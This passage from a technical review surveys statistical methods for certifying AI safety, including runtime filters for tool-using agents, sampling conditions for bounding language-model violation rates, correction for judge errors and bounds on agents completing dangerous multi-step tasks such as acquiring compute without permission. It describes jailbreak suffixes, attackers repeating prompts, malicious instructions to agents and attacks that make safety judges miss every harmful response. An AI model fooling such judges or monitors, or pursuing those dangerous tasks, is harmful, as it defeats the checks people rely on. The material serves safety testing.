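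The cap on the policy also limits the importance weights. The method uses them to estimate the compromise's expected loss from the safe policy's data, adding a worst-case allowance for the next trial. It starts with a small β and increases it until the estimate exceeds the user's limit r, then keeps the last value that passed. For losses between 0 and B, the expected loss on the next trial is at most

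r + max(r, B − r) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one of the records were different. With r = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.24. Like other conformal guarantees, this one is an average over datasets and has no δ.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial optimization problem that imitates protein design. The researchers could check exactly whether each sequence broke the problem's rules. Without a limit on the violation rate, more than 80% of sequences soon broke them. The method controlled the violation rate, and limits above 60% led to slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, on choosing training data, the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% limit.

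These limits are far above what a safety case would normally accept, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare violations. Computing the exact weights would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers used an approximation that the theorem does not cover. An artificial problem also cannot show that the starting policy is safe or that future inputs will resemble past ones, and the guarantee assumes both.

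### Certificates for agents and controllers

A software agent can do lasting damage in one step, for instance by deleting a database. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place a filter between the agent and its tools and bound the probability of such damage during a task. The bound applies to any agent behind the filter.

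The method represents the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. For each situation and action, the probabilities of the possible next situations are estimated from logs. A concentration inequality and a union bound give a range for all these probabilities at once. The certificate is the chance of harm if the agent always takes the worst permitted action and the true probabilities are the worst ones within that range. If this chance exceeds the user's limit, the method forbids more actions. The guarantee still holds after this search because it covers every possible choice of forbidden actions at once.

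The logs are not independent trials, since the agent's next action depends on what happened before. Baheri and Wei therefore decide in advance how many observations to use for each situation and action and discard any extra, so that the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality applies. If there are too few observations, they assume the worst case for that action.

The certificates were tested on a 7 × 7 grid with a forbidden area in the middle and moves that go wrong 16% of the time. The true risk could be computed exactly. The risk limit was 10% and δ was 5%, and a new filter was built from each of 100 independent datasets.

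| Logged episodes per dataset | Certificates that held | Average certificate | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

A method with an error rate of 5% would pass all 100 checks only 0.6% of the time, so the certificates are more conservative than necessary. With 12,000 episodes, the average certificate is about nine times the average true risk. The true risk rises with more data because the method can then permit more actions and still meet the limit.

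A second test used a simulated file system in which the logs contained no harmful events. A simpler method treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter prevented this by forbidding 4.2% of the combinations of situation and action. It also prevented all harm in 1,050 episodes with seven agents, six of them based on language models, although 26% of those episodes included a malicious instruction. Without the filter, one agent caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes.

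The filter needs a correct list of everything that each action could lead to. It also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past, which is true in the grid by design. Baheri and Wei show that if hidden history can change the next-step probabilities by a total of η, the certificate must rise by up to Tη/2 over T steps. With 16 steps and η = 0.01, this adds 8 percentage points, more than the certificate itself. Their statistical test can detect some violations of the assumption, and it detected one when they removed an important fact, but they acknowledge that passing the test does not prove that the assumption holds.

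*CORE-RL* addresses a simpler problem, in which a buyer can run a vendor's controller but cannot inspect it. The researchers trained controllers with four algorithms in each of three simulated environments and ran each controller for 10,000 episodes per setting. An episode counts as a failure if the controller does not complete the task or exceeds a safety limit. Otherwise, a controller could look safe by giving up early or look successful by ignoring the safety limit. For example, one controller failed at the task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%.

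To pass, a controller needed an upper bound of at most 5% on its failure rate. The researchers used a Bonferroni correction so that the bounds for all nine noise settings would hold together with 90% confidence. Without noise, only 2 of the 12 controllers passed. A third controller had an observed failure rate of 4.6%, but its bound was 5.1%. It would have passed narrowly without the correction.

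The researchers also used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average reward, with much less success. One controller had an average reward of 26 and a lower bound of −274. The margin of 300 implies that they assumed a reward range of 20,000, which makes the bound useless even with 10,000 episodes.

*CORE-RL* applies known bounds and does not check their coverage on repeated datasets. Its results show more about how much the choice of test conditions matters. One of the two controllers that passed had a failure rate of 2.9% without noise. The rate rose to 48% when the researchers added random noise of up to 10% to its observations and actions, and to 68% with normally distributed noise at the same setting. Each rate has a tight, valid bound, but the buyer cannot learn from the simulator which kind of noise the real equipment will have. The researchers say they still need to test the procedure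 in a real deployment.

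## Whether language model samples meet the conditions

In a simulator, the tester controls every source of randomness. A language model can come close to this if the tester fixes the weights, the prompt and the decoding settings, and changes only the random numbers from one run to the next. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, writes the response as

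y = f(x, ω),

where x is the prompt and ω stands for all the random numbers that the sampler uses. If each run gets an independent ω, the responses are i.i.d., because applying the same function to i.i.d. inputs gives i.i.d. outputs. The 0/1 losses are then i.i.d. too, provided the same judge scores them all.

The tokens in a response, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time, are not independent. Each token's probabilities depend on all the tokens before it, so a response that begins with "I can't" will very probably go on to refuse. Nazeri and colleagues also define harm so that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. A sample of 1,000 responses of 500 tokens each therefore contains 1,000 trials, not 500,000. Under this definition, a higher length limit can raise the violation rate but not lower it, so a bound from responses cut off at 512 tokens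 does not apply to a product that allows 4,000.

### One prompt or a pool of prompts

Mohandas writes R(x) for the violation rate of a single prompt x. The rate for a pool is the average of R(x) over the prompts in it. R(x) matters most when an attacker can repeat a request, while the pool's rate matters most when many users send different requests.

Suppose every prompt in a pool has R(x) = 1%. An attacker who sends one of them 100 times gets at least one violation 63% of the time. If 1% of prompts always lead to a violation and the rest never do, the pool's rate is also 1%, but repeating a prompt doesn't raise the attacker's chance of getting one.

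Real prompts lie between these extremes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) varied across the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At least one answer complied fully in 454 pairs of prompt and model, and for the median pair among these, an attacker would need about two tries to get full compliance. That median excludes prompts with an R(x) so low that none of the 20 answers complied fully, and these prompts matter most for a claim about rare violations.

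Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a test's average score into two parts. With n random prompts and K responses to each,

Var(p̂) = (V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance of R(x) between prompts and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the second part.

Suppose a company runs 10 random prompts 1,000 times each. In the pool where 1% of prompts always lead to a violation, W is zero, so the 10,000 responses contain no more information about the pool than 10 would, one per prompt. There is a 90% chance that all ten prompts are harmless. In that case, the company sees 10,000 clean responses and, if it treats them as independent trials, reports an upper bound of 0.03% when the true rate is 1%. The exact bound for ten clean trials is 25.9%. The 10,000 responses give a tight bound on the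 average rate for those ten prompts, but they are weak evidence about the pool.

For a fixed number of runs, N = nK, the variance is (KV + W)/N, so one response per prompt is never worse than several. Repeats make sense when prompts cost much more than runs, for instance because experts have to write them, but the gain is limited. In Miller's example, where R(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two responses per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

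A small set of prompts can miss the category with the highest compliance rate. In Larsen's data, that category was the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, at 45.9%, while the 15 prompts about self-harm received the same label almost every time. About a quarter of random samples of ten from the 876 prompts would contain no copyright request.

### Random numbers that are not fresh

Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always picks the most probable token. In theory, R(x) is then either 0 or 1, and running the same prompt again adds no information. Greedy tests with a new prompt each time still give independent trials, but the resulting bound applies to the greedy policy rather than the one that samples. If every prompt had a 10% chance of a harmful one-word answer and a 90% chance of a one-word refusal under sampling, greedy decoding would produce no violations. Miller advises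 against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because it can shift the average score in this way.

A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. Reusing a seed with the same prompt should reproduce the same response. Reusing it across different prompts can also make the responses dependent on each other. Suppose a test sends 1,000 prompts to a server that restarts its generator from the same seed for every request, and the model gives a harmful answer to any prompt whenever the first random number is below 0.01. All 1,000 prompts get the same first number, so either every response is a violation or none is. If each test uses a new random seed, 99% of tests will find no violations, even though the true violation rate is 1%.

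Cached responses cause a similar problem. If a server stores its answers and returns the stored one when a prompt is repeated, 1,000 runs of that prompt contain only one draw. Storing only the model's intermediate calculations for a prompt is much less of a concern, because the sampler still draws new tokens.

### Results that depend on server load

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 1,000 greedy runs of a prompt about Richard Feynman on a large open-weight Qwen model. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City.

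The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size), which varies with other users' traffic. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the texts diverge from there. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant code, which adds in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 runs then gave the same text. In a speed test on a smaller model, this code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

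Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often such changes occur in a model with half a billion parameters. Over 32,640 predictions with 16-bit numbers, batching changed the top token 62 times, always when the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. With 32-bit numbers, it never changed the top token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found that 32-bit precision almost eliminated the differences between greedy runs on different types and numbers of GPUs.

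This variation cannot replace random sampling. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found identical error statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the server switches between a few fixed ways of doing the calculation. Requests in the same batch share its size, so their errors may be related. A test run at night may also miss the load of a busy afternoon, in which case its trials come from the wrong distribution.

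Batching seems to have a small effect on safety labels. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring flagged 0.51% of safety labels as changed, but a manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 candidate changes, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Batching appears to be the cause, because when Kadadekar reran 55 of the candidates, 22 changed label with the standard software and none did with batch-invariant code.

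Some of these changes cancel out. In the 15-model study, 159 answers went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. A tester can probably ignore the effect when certifying a violation rate of 5%, but cannot when certifying 0.1%.

Larsen found much more instability at temperature 0, where 5% to 12% of prompts changed label across five runs. But all of these prompts were harmful requests, there were three possible labels, and each prompt's label had five chances to differ. The judge caused some of the changes. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the five responses were identical for 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them.

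### Shared memory and changing models

An agent carries messages, notes and files from one step to the next, so its steps are not independent trials. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied recorded runs of up to 50 steps with four models and found that errors at different steps were correlated. It is therefore natural to treat a whole run as one trial. Observing no violations in 100 independent runs bounds the chance of a violation in a run at 3.0%, however many steps each run has.

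The runs also need to be independent. If the first run leaves a note in shared memory that warns against a risky tool, every later run inherits the warning, and 100 clean runs may amount to one trial. Resetting the memory, files and accounts before each run solves this. But if the deployed agent will keep its memory, the reset agent is a different policy. The tester should then simulate many histories, each from a fresh start, and count each as one trial.

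A model tested through a provider's programming interface (API) may change during the test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect this. They send the one-letter prompt "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, they use a permutation test, which shuffles the old and new measurements to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. In experiments on open models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

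Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For six of the providers, they detected between 0.8 (Chutes) and 2.2 (Fireworks) changes per endpoint per year. At one change a year, a month-long test has about an 8% chance of spanning a change. Their method does not distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, so many of these changes may have had no effect on safety.

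Version names offer limited protection against unannounced model changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine provide dated or numbered versions, but none publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one in the safety report. The name "deepseek-chat" has referred to several versions of the model since it became available in May 2024.

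If the model changes partway through a test for reasons unrelated to the results, the bound still holds for the average violation rate over the trials. Suppose 900 trials of the old version and 100 of the new one all finish without a violation. The upper bound on the average rate is 0.30%, but the bound for the new version, which users will get, is 3.0%.

### Questions about one passage, prompts from one template

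Prompts can depend on each other even when each response uses fresh random numbers. Miller measured the effect on three capability tests, using Anthropic's models, by comparing the usual standard error with the clustered one. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains each mathematics problem in several languages. The last column of the table gives an effective sample size, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the usual one.

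| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

Ignoring the groups of questions in DROP makes the error bars about three times too narrow. Ignoring them in RACE-H barely changes the error bars, so a tester cannot tell from the grouping alone how much information is lost. For MGSM, the design-effect formula gives a correlation of about 0.28 between two versions of the same problem.

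After a clean test the clustered standard error is zero, so a claim about rare violations still needs the bound from group averages.

Suppose a tester writes one jailbreak template and inserts 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests into it. This gives 1,000 trials for a claim about that template but only one for a claim about jailbreak templates in general, and the variation between templates can't be estimated from a single example. Paraphrasing the template 1,000 times would not help much, so the tester needs more templates from independent sources to support the general claim.

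### Scores without a natural limit

A reward model, which developers use in training to score the quality of responses, can usually output any real number, unlike a judge that answers yes or no. The standard 16-bit number format limits scores to between −65,504 and 65,504, but this range is too wide to be useful in practice. It gives a Hoeffding margin of about 5,070 points after 1,000 trials. A threshold works here as it does for losses in dollars, but the tester has to justify it separately because a reward score has no fixed meaning.

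Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero but have no lower limit. An event with probability one in a thousand has a log-probability of −6.9, and one with probability one in a billion has −20.7. Without further assumptions, a finite sample therefore gives no lower bound on the average log-probability of a refusal.

If a single token decides whether a response is a violation, the tester can use the probability of a harmful token as a graded loss, which always lies between 0 and 1. This removes W, the variance between responses to the same prompt, and leaves only the variance between prompts. Miller recommends the same approach for multiple-choice tests.

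### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The violation rate depends on how a violation is defined, even if the judge makes no errors. For Gemma 3 12B, Larsen's judge labelled 78.5% of the responses as refusals and 14.4% as partial compliance. The violation rate on those prompts is therefore about 7% if partial compliance is acceptable and 21.5% if it is not.

Real judges also make mistakes. Let T be the chance that the judge flags a violation, and f the chance that it flags a harmless response. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

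flagged rate = f + (T − f) × p.

The right-hand side equals Tp + f(1 − p), which is at least Tp. It follows that

p ≤ flagged rate / T.

If the flagged rate is at most 0.01 and the judge flags at least 80% of violations, the true violation rate is at most 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125.

Both numbers are estimated from data, so the tester has to divide δ between them. Suppose the judge flags 5 of the company's 1,000 responses and 90 of a separate set of 100 violations that people have confirmed. With an error probability of 2.5% for each estimate, the flagged rate is at most 1.16% and T is at least 82.4%. By the union bound, both statements hold with probability at least 95%, and together they give an upper bound on p of 1.41%. With a perfect judge, the bound would be 1.05%.

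False alarms make this bound looser but not invalid, and the company can remove them by having people review the flagged responses. If the reviewers confirm 3 of the 5, the company can bound the rate of confirmed violations, which is exactly Tp, and the upper bound on p falls to 1.06%. This review is worthwhile because judges can raise many false alarms in jailbreak tests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged, and only 1,437 were harmful. The study did not label unflagged responses, so it provides much less evidence about how many violations judges miss.

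Missed violations are a more serious problem, because they make the bound too low. They are also hard to measure, because at a violation rate of 0.5%, people would have to read about 20,000 random responses to find 100 violations. A tester will often have to collect violations elsewhere, for example from a less safe model, and assume that the judge catches the same share in the real test.

That assumption can fail. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changes to features such as response style could raise the share of violations a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If T were that much lower in the company's test, at 58.4% instead of 82.4%, the bound would rise from 1.41% to 1.99%. Deliberate attacks made some judges miss every harmful response, and in that case a low flagged rate gives no upper bound.

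Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate p by solving the same equation, a method Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They simulated a judge that wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage, while the uncorrected intervals had almost no coverage for most values of the true accuracy. The correction also works when violations are more common in the labelled set than in the test, as they will be if the tester collects them on purpose. But it assumes that T and f are the same in both, so it does not solve the problem of style.

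Both papers rely on normal approximations. In the formula that Feng and colleagues use, a judge that makes no mistakes on the labelled set adds no uncertainty, even if that set is small. The same failure produces a zero-width interval when a test finds no violations. For rare violations, dividing one exact bound by another is safer, although it usually gives a wider interval.

### Checks and repairs

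A tester can check most of these conditions before computing a bound.

| Condition | Usual breach | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random numbers for each run | Greedy decoding, reused seeds, cached responses | Repeat some prompts and look for identical texts | Use a new seed for each request, turn off response caching, and use the deployed temperature |
| Same calculation in test and deployment | Batch size or hardware differs | Run the same prompts alone and in batches | Use batch-invariant code or 32-bit numbers in both, or test under realistic load |
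| Separate runs | Shared memory, files or accounts | Compare the starting state of each run | Reset everything and count each run or history as one trial |
| Same model throughout | Silent update | Track log-probabilities during the test | Host a fixed copy of the weights, or restart the test after a change |
| Independent prompts | Repeated prompts, shared passages, one template | Record the source of every prompt and count the sources | Average within groups and collect more sources |
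| Known range of losses | Reward scores, log-probabilities | Write down the range before the test | Use probabilities or a threshold chosen in advance |
| Correct labels | Judge misses violations | Measure the catch rate on confirmed violations similar to those in the test | Divide by a lower bound on the catch rate and reserve part of δ for it |

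## Experiments that bound violation rates of language models

Published experiments with language models bound several quantities, only some of which are violation rates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) bounds a cost that a second model assigns to responses from models trained with a method called HC-RLHF. *C-SafeGen* bounds the score of a guardrail model, which checks responses for harmful content. Nazeri and colleagues bound the violation rate for a single prompt, as does Mohandas. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests whether an agent succeeds often enough at an ordinary task.

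| Study | Bounded quantity | Method | Size of the test | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | Average learned cost | Student's t | 30 runs on 1,000 prompts each | 10% |
| *C-SafeGen* | Average guardrail score | Hoeffding-Bentkus | not reported | not reported |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Violation rate for one prompt | Clopper-Pearson, and a sum of known probabilities | about 11 to 95 responses | 5%, and none for the sum |
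| Mohandas | Violation rate for one prompt | Hoeffding-type sequence | up to 40 responses | 5% |
| Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues | Chance of completing a task in B attempts | Likelihood of a record with no successes | 10 attempts at each of 4 milestones | 2.5% |
| Bhardwaj | Pass rate of an agent | Wilson interval | 50 or 100 trials | 5% |

### Scores from another model

HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, so its candidate model has to pass a held-out safety test. The training data include pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the more harmful one. A cost model C learns to predict these labels:

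P(A is labelled more harmful than B) = 1/(1 + exp(C(B) − C(A))).

A reward model learns helpfulness from similar pairs. Training then maximizes the reward subject to

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the user's limit. K depends on δ, the batch size and the number of responses in the safety test, and Chittepu and colleagues make it large on purpose. With δ = 10%, a batch of 64 and 4,000 test responses, the average cost in training would have to be about 0.69 standard deviations below the limit, while the safety test itself requires only 0.02. This pessimism allows for the fact that training reuses the same data many times, and it makes the candidate more likely to pass.

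The safety test adds a margin from Student's t distribution to the average cost of the held-out responses. The theorem assumes that this average has a normal distribution, so in practice the method is quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the cost had a known range, but a learned cost normally doesn't. The published algorithm omits a step and compares the upper bound on the average cost with zero instead of τ, so with τ = −4 it could accept a model whose average cost is −1.

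To check the error probability, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, τ = 0 and δ = 10%, resampling the training data each time. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all had an acceptable average cost on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, this would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the error probability, just below δ, but they are not independent because the resampled datasets overlap. Since every candidate was acceptable, the experiment also doesn't show whether the safety test would reject an unacceptable one.

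A second experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B with 72,000 training samples, 4,000 samples for the safety test and five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no safety test, missed the two strictest. The experiment had only one run per limit, so it gives little evidence of how often either method fails. The third model, Qwen2.5-3B, appears only in comparisons of response quality.

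The larger difficulty is that the labels do not determine where zero falls on the cost scale. The formula for the labels depends only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the labels equally well but could turn a pass into a fail. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF drops these terms, so its limit of zero has no clear meaning.

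A model can also pass on average cost despite frequent violations. If 10% of responses have a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes. In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's responses had a cost above zero, the cost model's threshold for harm. The same test data could be used to bound this share directly. If 40 of 4,000 responses had a positive cost, the exact binomial bound at δ = 10% would be about 1.2%. This bound would not assume normality, but it would still depend on the cost model's scores.

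*C-SafeGen* defines its loss as 1 minus a guardrail model's estimate of the probability that the response is safe. This loss always lies between 0 and 1, as the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound requires. The system generates text one claim (roughly a sentence) at a time. After each claim, the guardrail scores the text so far, and if the risk is too high, the system deletes the last claim and tries again.

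The experiments in *C-SafeGen* used two Llama-3.1 models and harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with suffixes optimized to make the models comply. The average score on test prompts stayed below the bound for all six ways of generating responses, and claim-by-claim checking had the lowest risk. In a separate experiment, every certified setting of the system stayed below a limit of 10%. But the paper gives neither the number of calibration prompts nor δ, so readers cannot recompute the bounds or judge how surprising a failure would have been.

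The main theorem needs rewording. It states that the risk of a response is at most the computed bound with probability at least 1 − δ, but the method bounds the average risk. Suppose 10% of responses score 1 and the rest score 0, and the bound is 12%. Then 10% of responses exceed the bound, even if δ is 1%. The proof for choosing among several settings also multiplies probabilities as if the tests were independent, but they are not if they share calibration data. The union bound gives the same guarantee without that assumption.

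A more serious problem arises when the same guardrail both filters the responses and scores them. Suppose each response is a single claim and 20% are harmful. The guardrail detects 90% of the harmful ones and gives everything else a score of 0. After filtering, the average score is 0, yet 2.4% of the remaining responses are harmful. Dividing the average score by the guardrail's detection rate, as for other imperfect judges, doesn't help, because the filter has removed every violation the guardrail can detect and its detection rate on the rest is zero. People or an independent judge would have to score the final responses.

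Deleting and retrying claims, without the extra resampling step in *C-SafeGen*, does not generally give the same distribution as generating whole responses and keeping the approved ones, although the paper states that it does. Suppose a response is equally likely to begin with claim A or claim B, and every continuation of A is acceptable but only 10% of the continuations of B are. If whole responses are generated and only the approved ones are kept, about 9% of them begin with B, but if only the second claim is retried, 50% do. The risk bound still holds because it treats the whole system as a black box.

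### One prompt, from above and below

Nazeri and colleagues mostly don't use a learned score. Their prompts ask for things such as the ingredients of an explosive, and in three of the four experiments a response counts as harmful if it contains any of three listed terms. The labels are exact but crude, since a refusal that mentions one of the terms also counts as harmful.

Each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. Phi-4's responses to one prompt were fairly long, so the budget allowed only about 12 at most settings. All were harmless, and the upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval at δ = 5% was 26.4%. Llama 3.2 3B gave much shorter responses to a similar prompt, so the budget allowed about 95 at a temperature of 0.2, and the upper end was 3.8%. With a single fixed prompt, the i.i.d. condition is easy to meet, so the main difficulty is getting enough responses.

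The lower end of the interval is zero after any test with no violations. Nazeri and colleagues get a positive lower bound by using the exact probability that the model gives to each token, which sampling does not use.

Their method treats all possible responses as a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. A path from the root to a leaf spells out a complete response, whose probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path. The full tree is far too large to search, but part of it is enough for a lower bound. Since a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows, the search can stop at a harmful partial response and count the probability of all its continuations at once. If the search finds several harmful partial responses, none of which continues another, their probabilities add up:

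p ≥ P(first) + P(second) + …

For example, suppose the model begins with "Sure" 5% of the time, and 2% of those responses become harmful at the next token. Then p is at least 5% × 2% = 0.1%, whatever happens in the rest of the tree. The calculation involves no random sample, so the bound has no failure probability δ.

To guide the search toward harmful responses, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model, average the internal activations for each group, and take the difference between the averages as a direction associated with harm. The search prioritizes probable partial responses whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful responses, so the lower bound is weaker but still valid.

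The search considers only the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens and gives the others a probability of zero, so the bound applies to a sampler with the same cutoff. For the bound to be certain, the sum must also count each harmful path only once. The second phase of the published algorithm does not remove a harmful path after counting it, so working code has to add that step.

For Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 1.0, the lower bound was about 4 × 10^−7 and the upper bound was 5.2%, a ratio of about 120,000. For Phi-4, the lower bound was about 2 × 10^−14 at a temperature of 1.0, and the search found nothing at 0.2. If Llama's true rate equaled its lower bound, a tester would need about 2.4 million responses on average to see a harmful one. The lower bound can therefore disprove a claim of perfect safety with much less computation than sampling, but a claim that the rate is acceptably low still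 depends on the upper bound.

Developers can also use the search to find what to fix. In one experiment, it found an odd opening token that consistently ranked among the ten most likely, and the model gave harmful responses after it.

### Certifying a prompt before answering it

Mohandas moves the test into the deployed system, in a method called chance-constrained inference. For each question, the system generates responses one at a time, and an automatic verifier labels each as valid or not. After n responses, the system computes the interval p̂ ± rₙ, with

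rₙ = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)).

If the whole interval is at or below the user's limit, the system certifies the question and returns the next response it generates. It declines to answer if the whole interval is above the limit or if it reaches the maximum number of responses without a decision.

Because the system can stop at any time, it needs a confidence sequence, and Mohandas states that these intervals all contain the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. This is false when the true rate is one half. At δ = 5%, the formula becomes

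rₙ² = (ln ln(2n) + 4.06)/(2n).

When the true rate is one half, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the gap between the empirical and true rates keeps returning to about √(ln ln n/(2n)). The boundary has the same leading term and is higher only by a constant inside the root.

The law itself does not settle whether a constant is enough, but a sharper result, the Kolmogorov-Erdős-Feller integral test, does. Let φ(n) be the boundary measured in standard errors. The empirical rate crosses it infinitely often with probability 1 if the sum

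Σ φ(n) exp(−φ(n)²/2)/n

is infinite, and only finitely often if the sum is finite. Here φ(n)²/2 = ln ln(2n) + 4.06, so the exponential equals about 0.017/ln(2n). The terms are then at least a constant times 1/(n ln n), and the sum of those is infinite. A tester who continued forever would be certain to see the interval miss the true rate at some point. The valid formula from Howard and colleagues has a larger coefficient on the double logarithm, 0.72 instead of 0.5 after squaring, and this is enough to make the sum finite.

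The error has little practical effect, because the chance of a crossing grows very slowly. A rough calculation suggests that it stays below 5% for at least the first million responses, and the experiments stopped at 40. But the theorem is stated for every n, and the proof does not establish that.

The number of responses the method needs matters more in practice. To certify a limit of 1%, the printed rule needs about 32,300 responses without a violation, compared with 299 for the exact bound at a fixed n. Wrong labels shift the count for every method, and Hoeffding's inequality does not protect against them, although Mohandas chose a Hoeffding-type bound partly because verifiers make mistakes. The labels are 0 or 1, so a betting or mixture method for binomial data would be valid and need far fewer responses.

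The experiments used a limit of 40%, which would be far too high for most safety requirements. LLaMA-3.3-70B answered factual questions grouped as easy, medium or hard. The system certified all the easy questions, after 9.3 responses on average, and half of the medium ones. It rejected all the hard ones, which included questions about future events, after 6.1 responses on average.

The experiments that produced these averages must have used a different rule or different settings from those stated, so they are not evidence that the printed rule works. With δ = 5% and a limit of 40%, the printed rule's interval is too wide to certify any question before the 17th response, even if all the responses are valid, or to reject any question before the 7th, even if all are invalid.

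Even a correct version would leave some risk for individual questions. If the model's violation rate on a question is 60%, the system should rarely certify that question. When it does, the response it returns is still invalid 60% of the time.

### From failed attempts to a whole campaign

Some tests give agents dangerous tasks with several steps, such as acquiring computing resources without permission. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so testers divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. Success at a milestone is the outcome testers hope not to see. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what observing no successes in testing implies for an agent that makes many attempts after deployment.

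Their example has four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. If the success probabilities are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, this record has probability

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10.

The tester rules out every combination of p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ that makes the record less probable than δ = 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row, p₁p₂p₃p₄, is largest when each probability is about 8.8%, which gives about 0.006%. If the tester instead computed a separate exact bound for each milestone, using a quarter of δ each time, each bound would be 39.8% and their product would be 2.5%, about 400 times as high.

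The next step depends on what the agent loses when it fails. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so by the union bound

P(completion) ≤ (B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄.

This is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk raises the limit to 185.

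If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same 40 failures therefore certify only 10 attempts.

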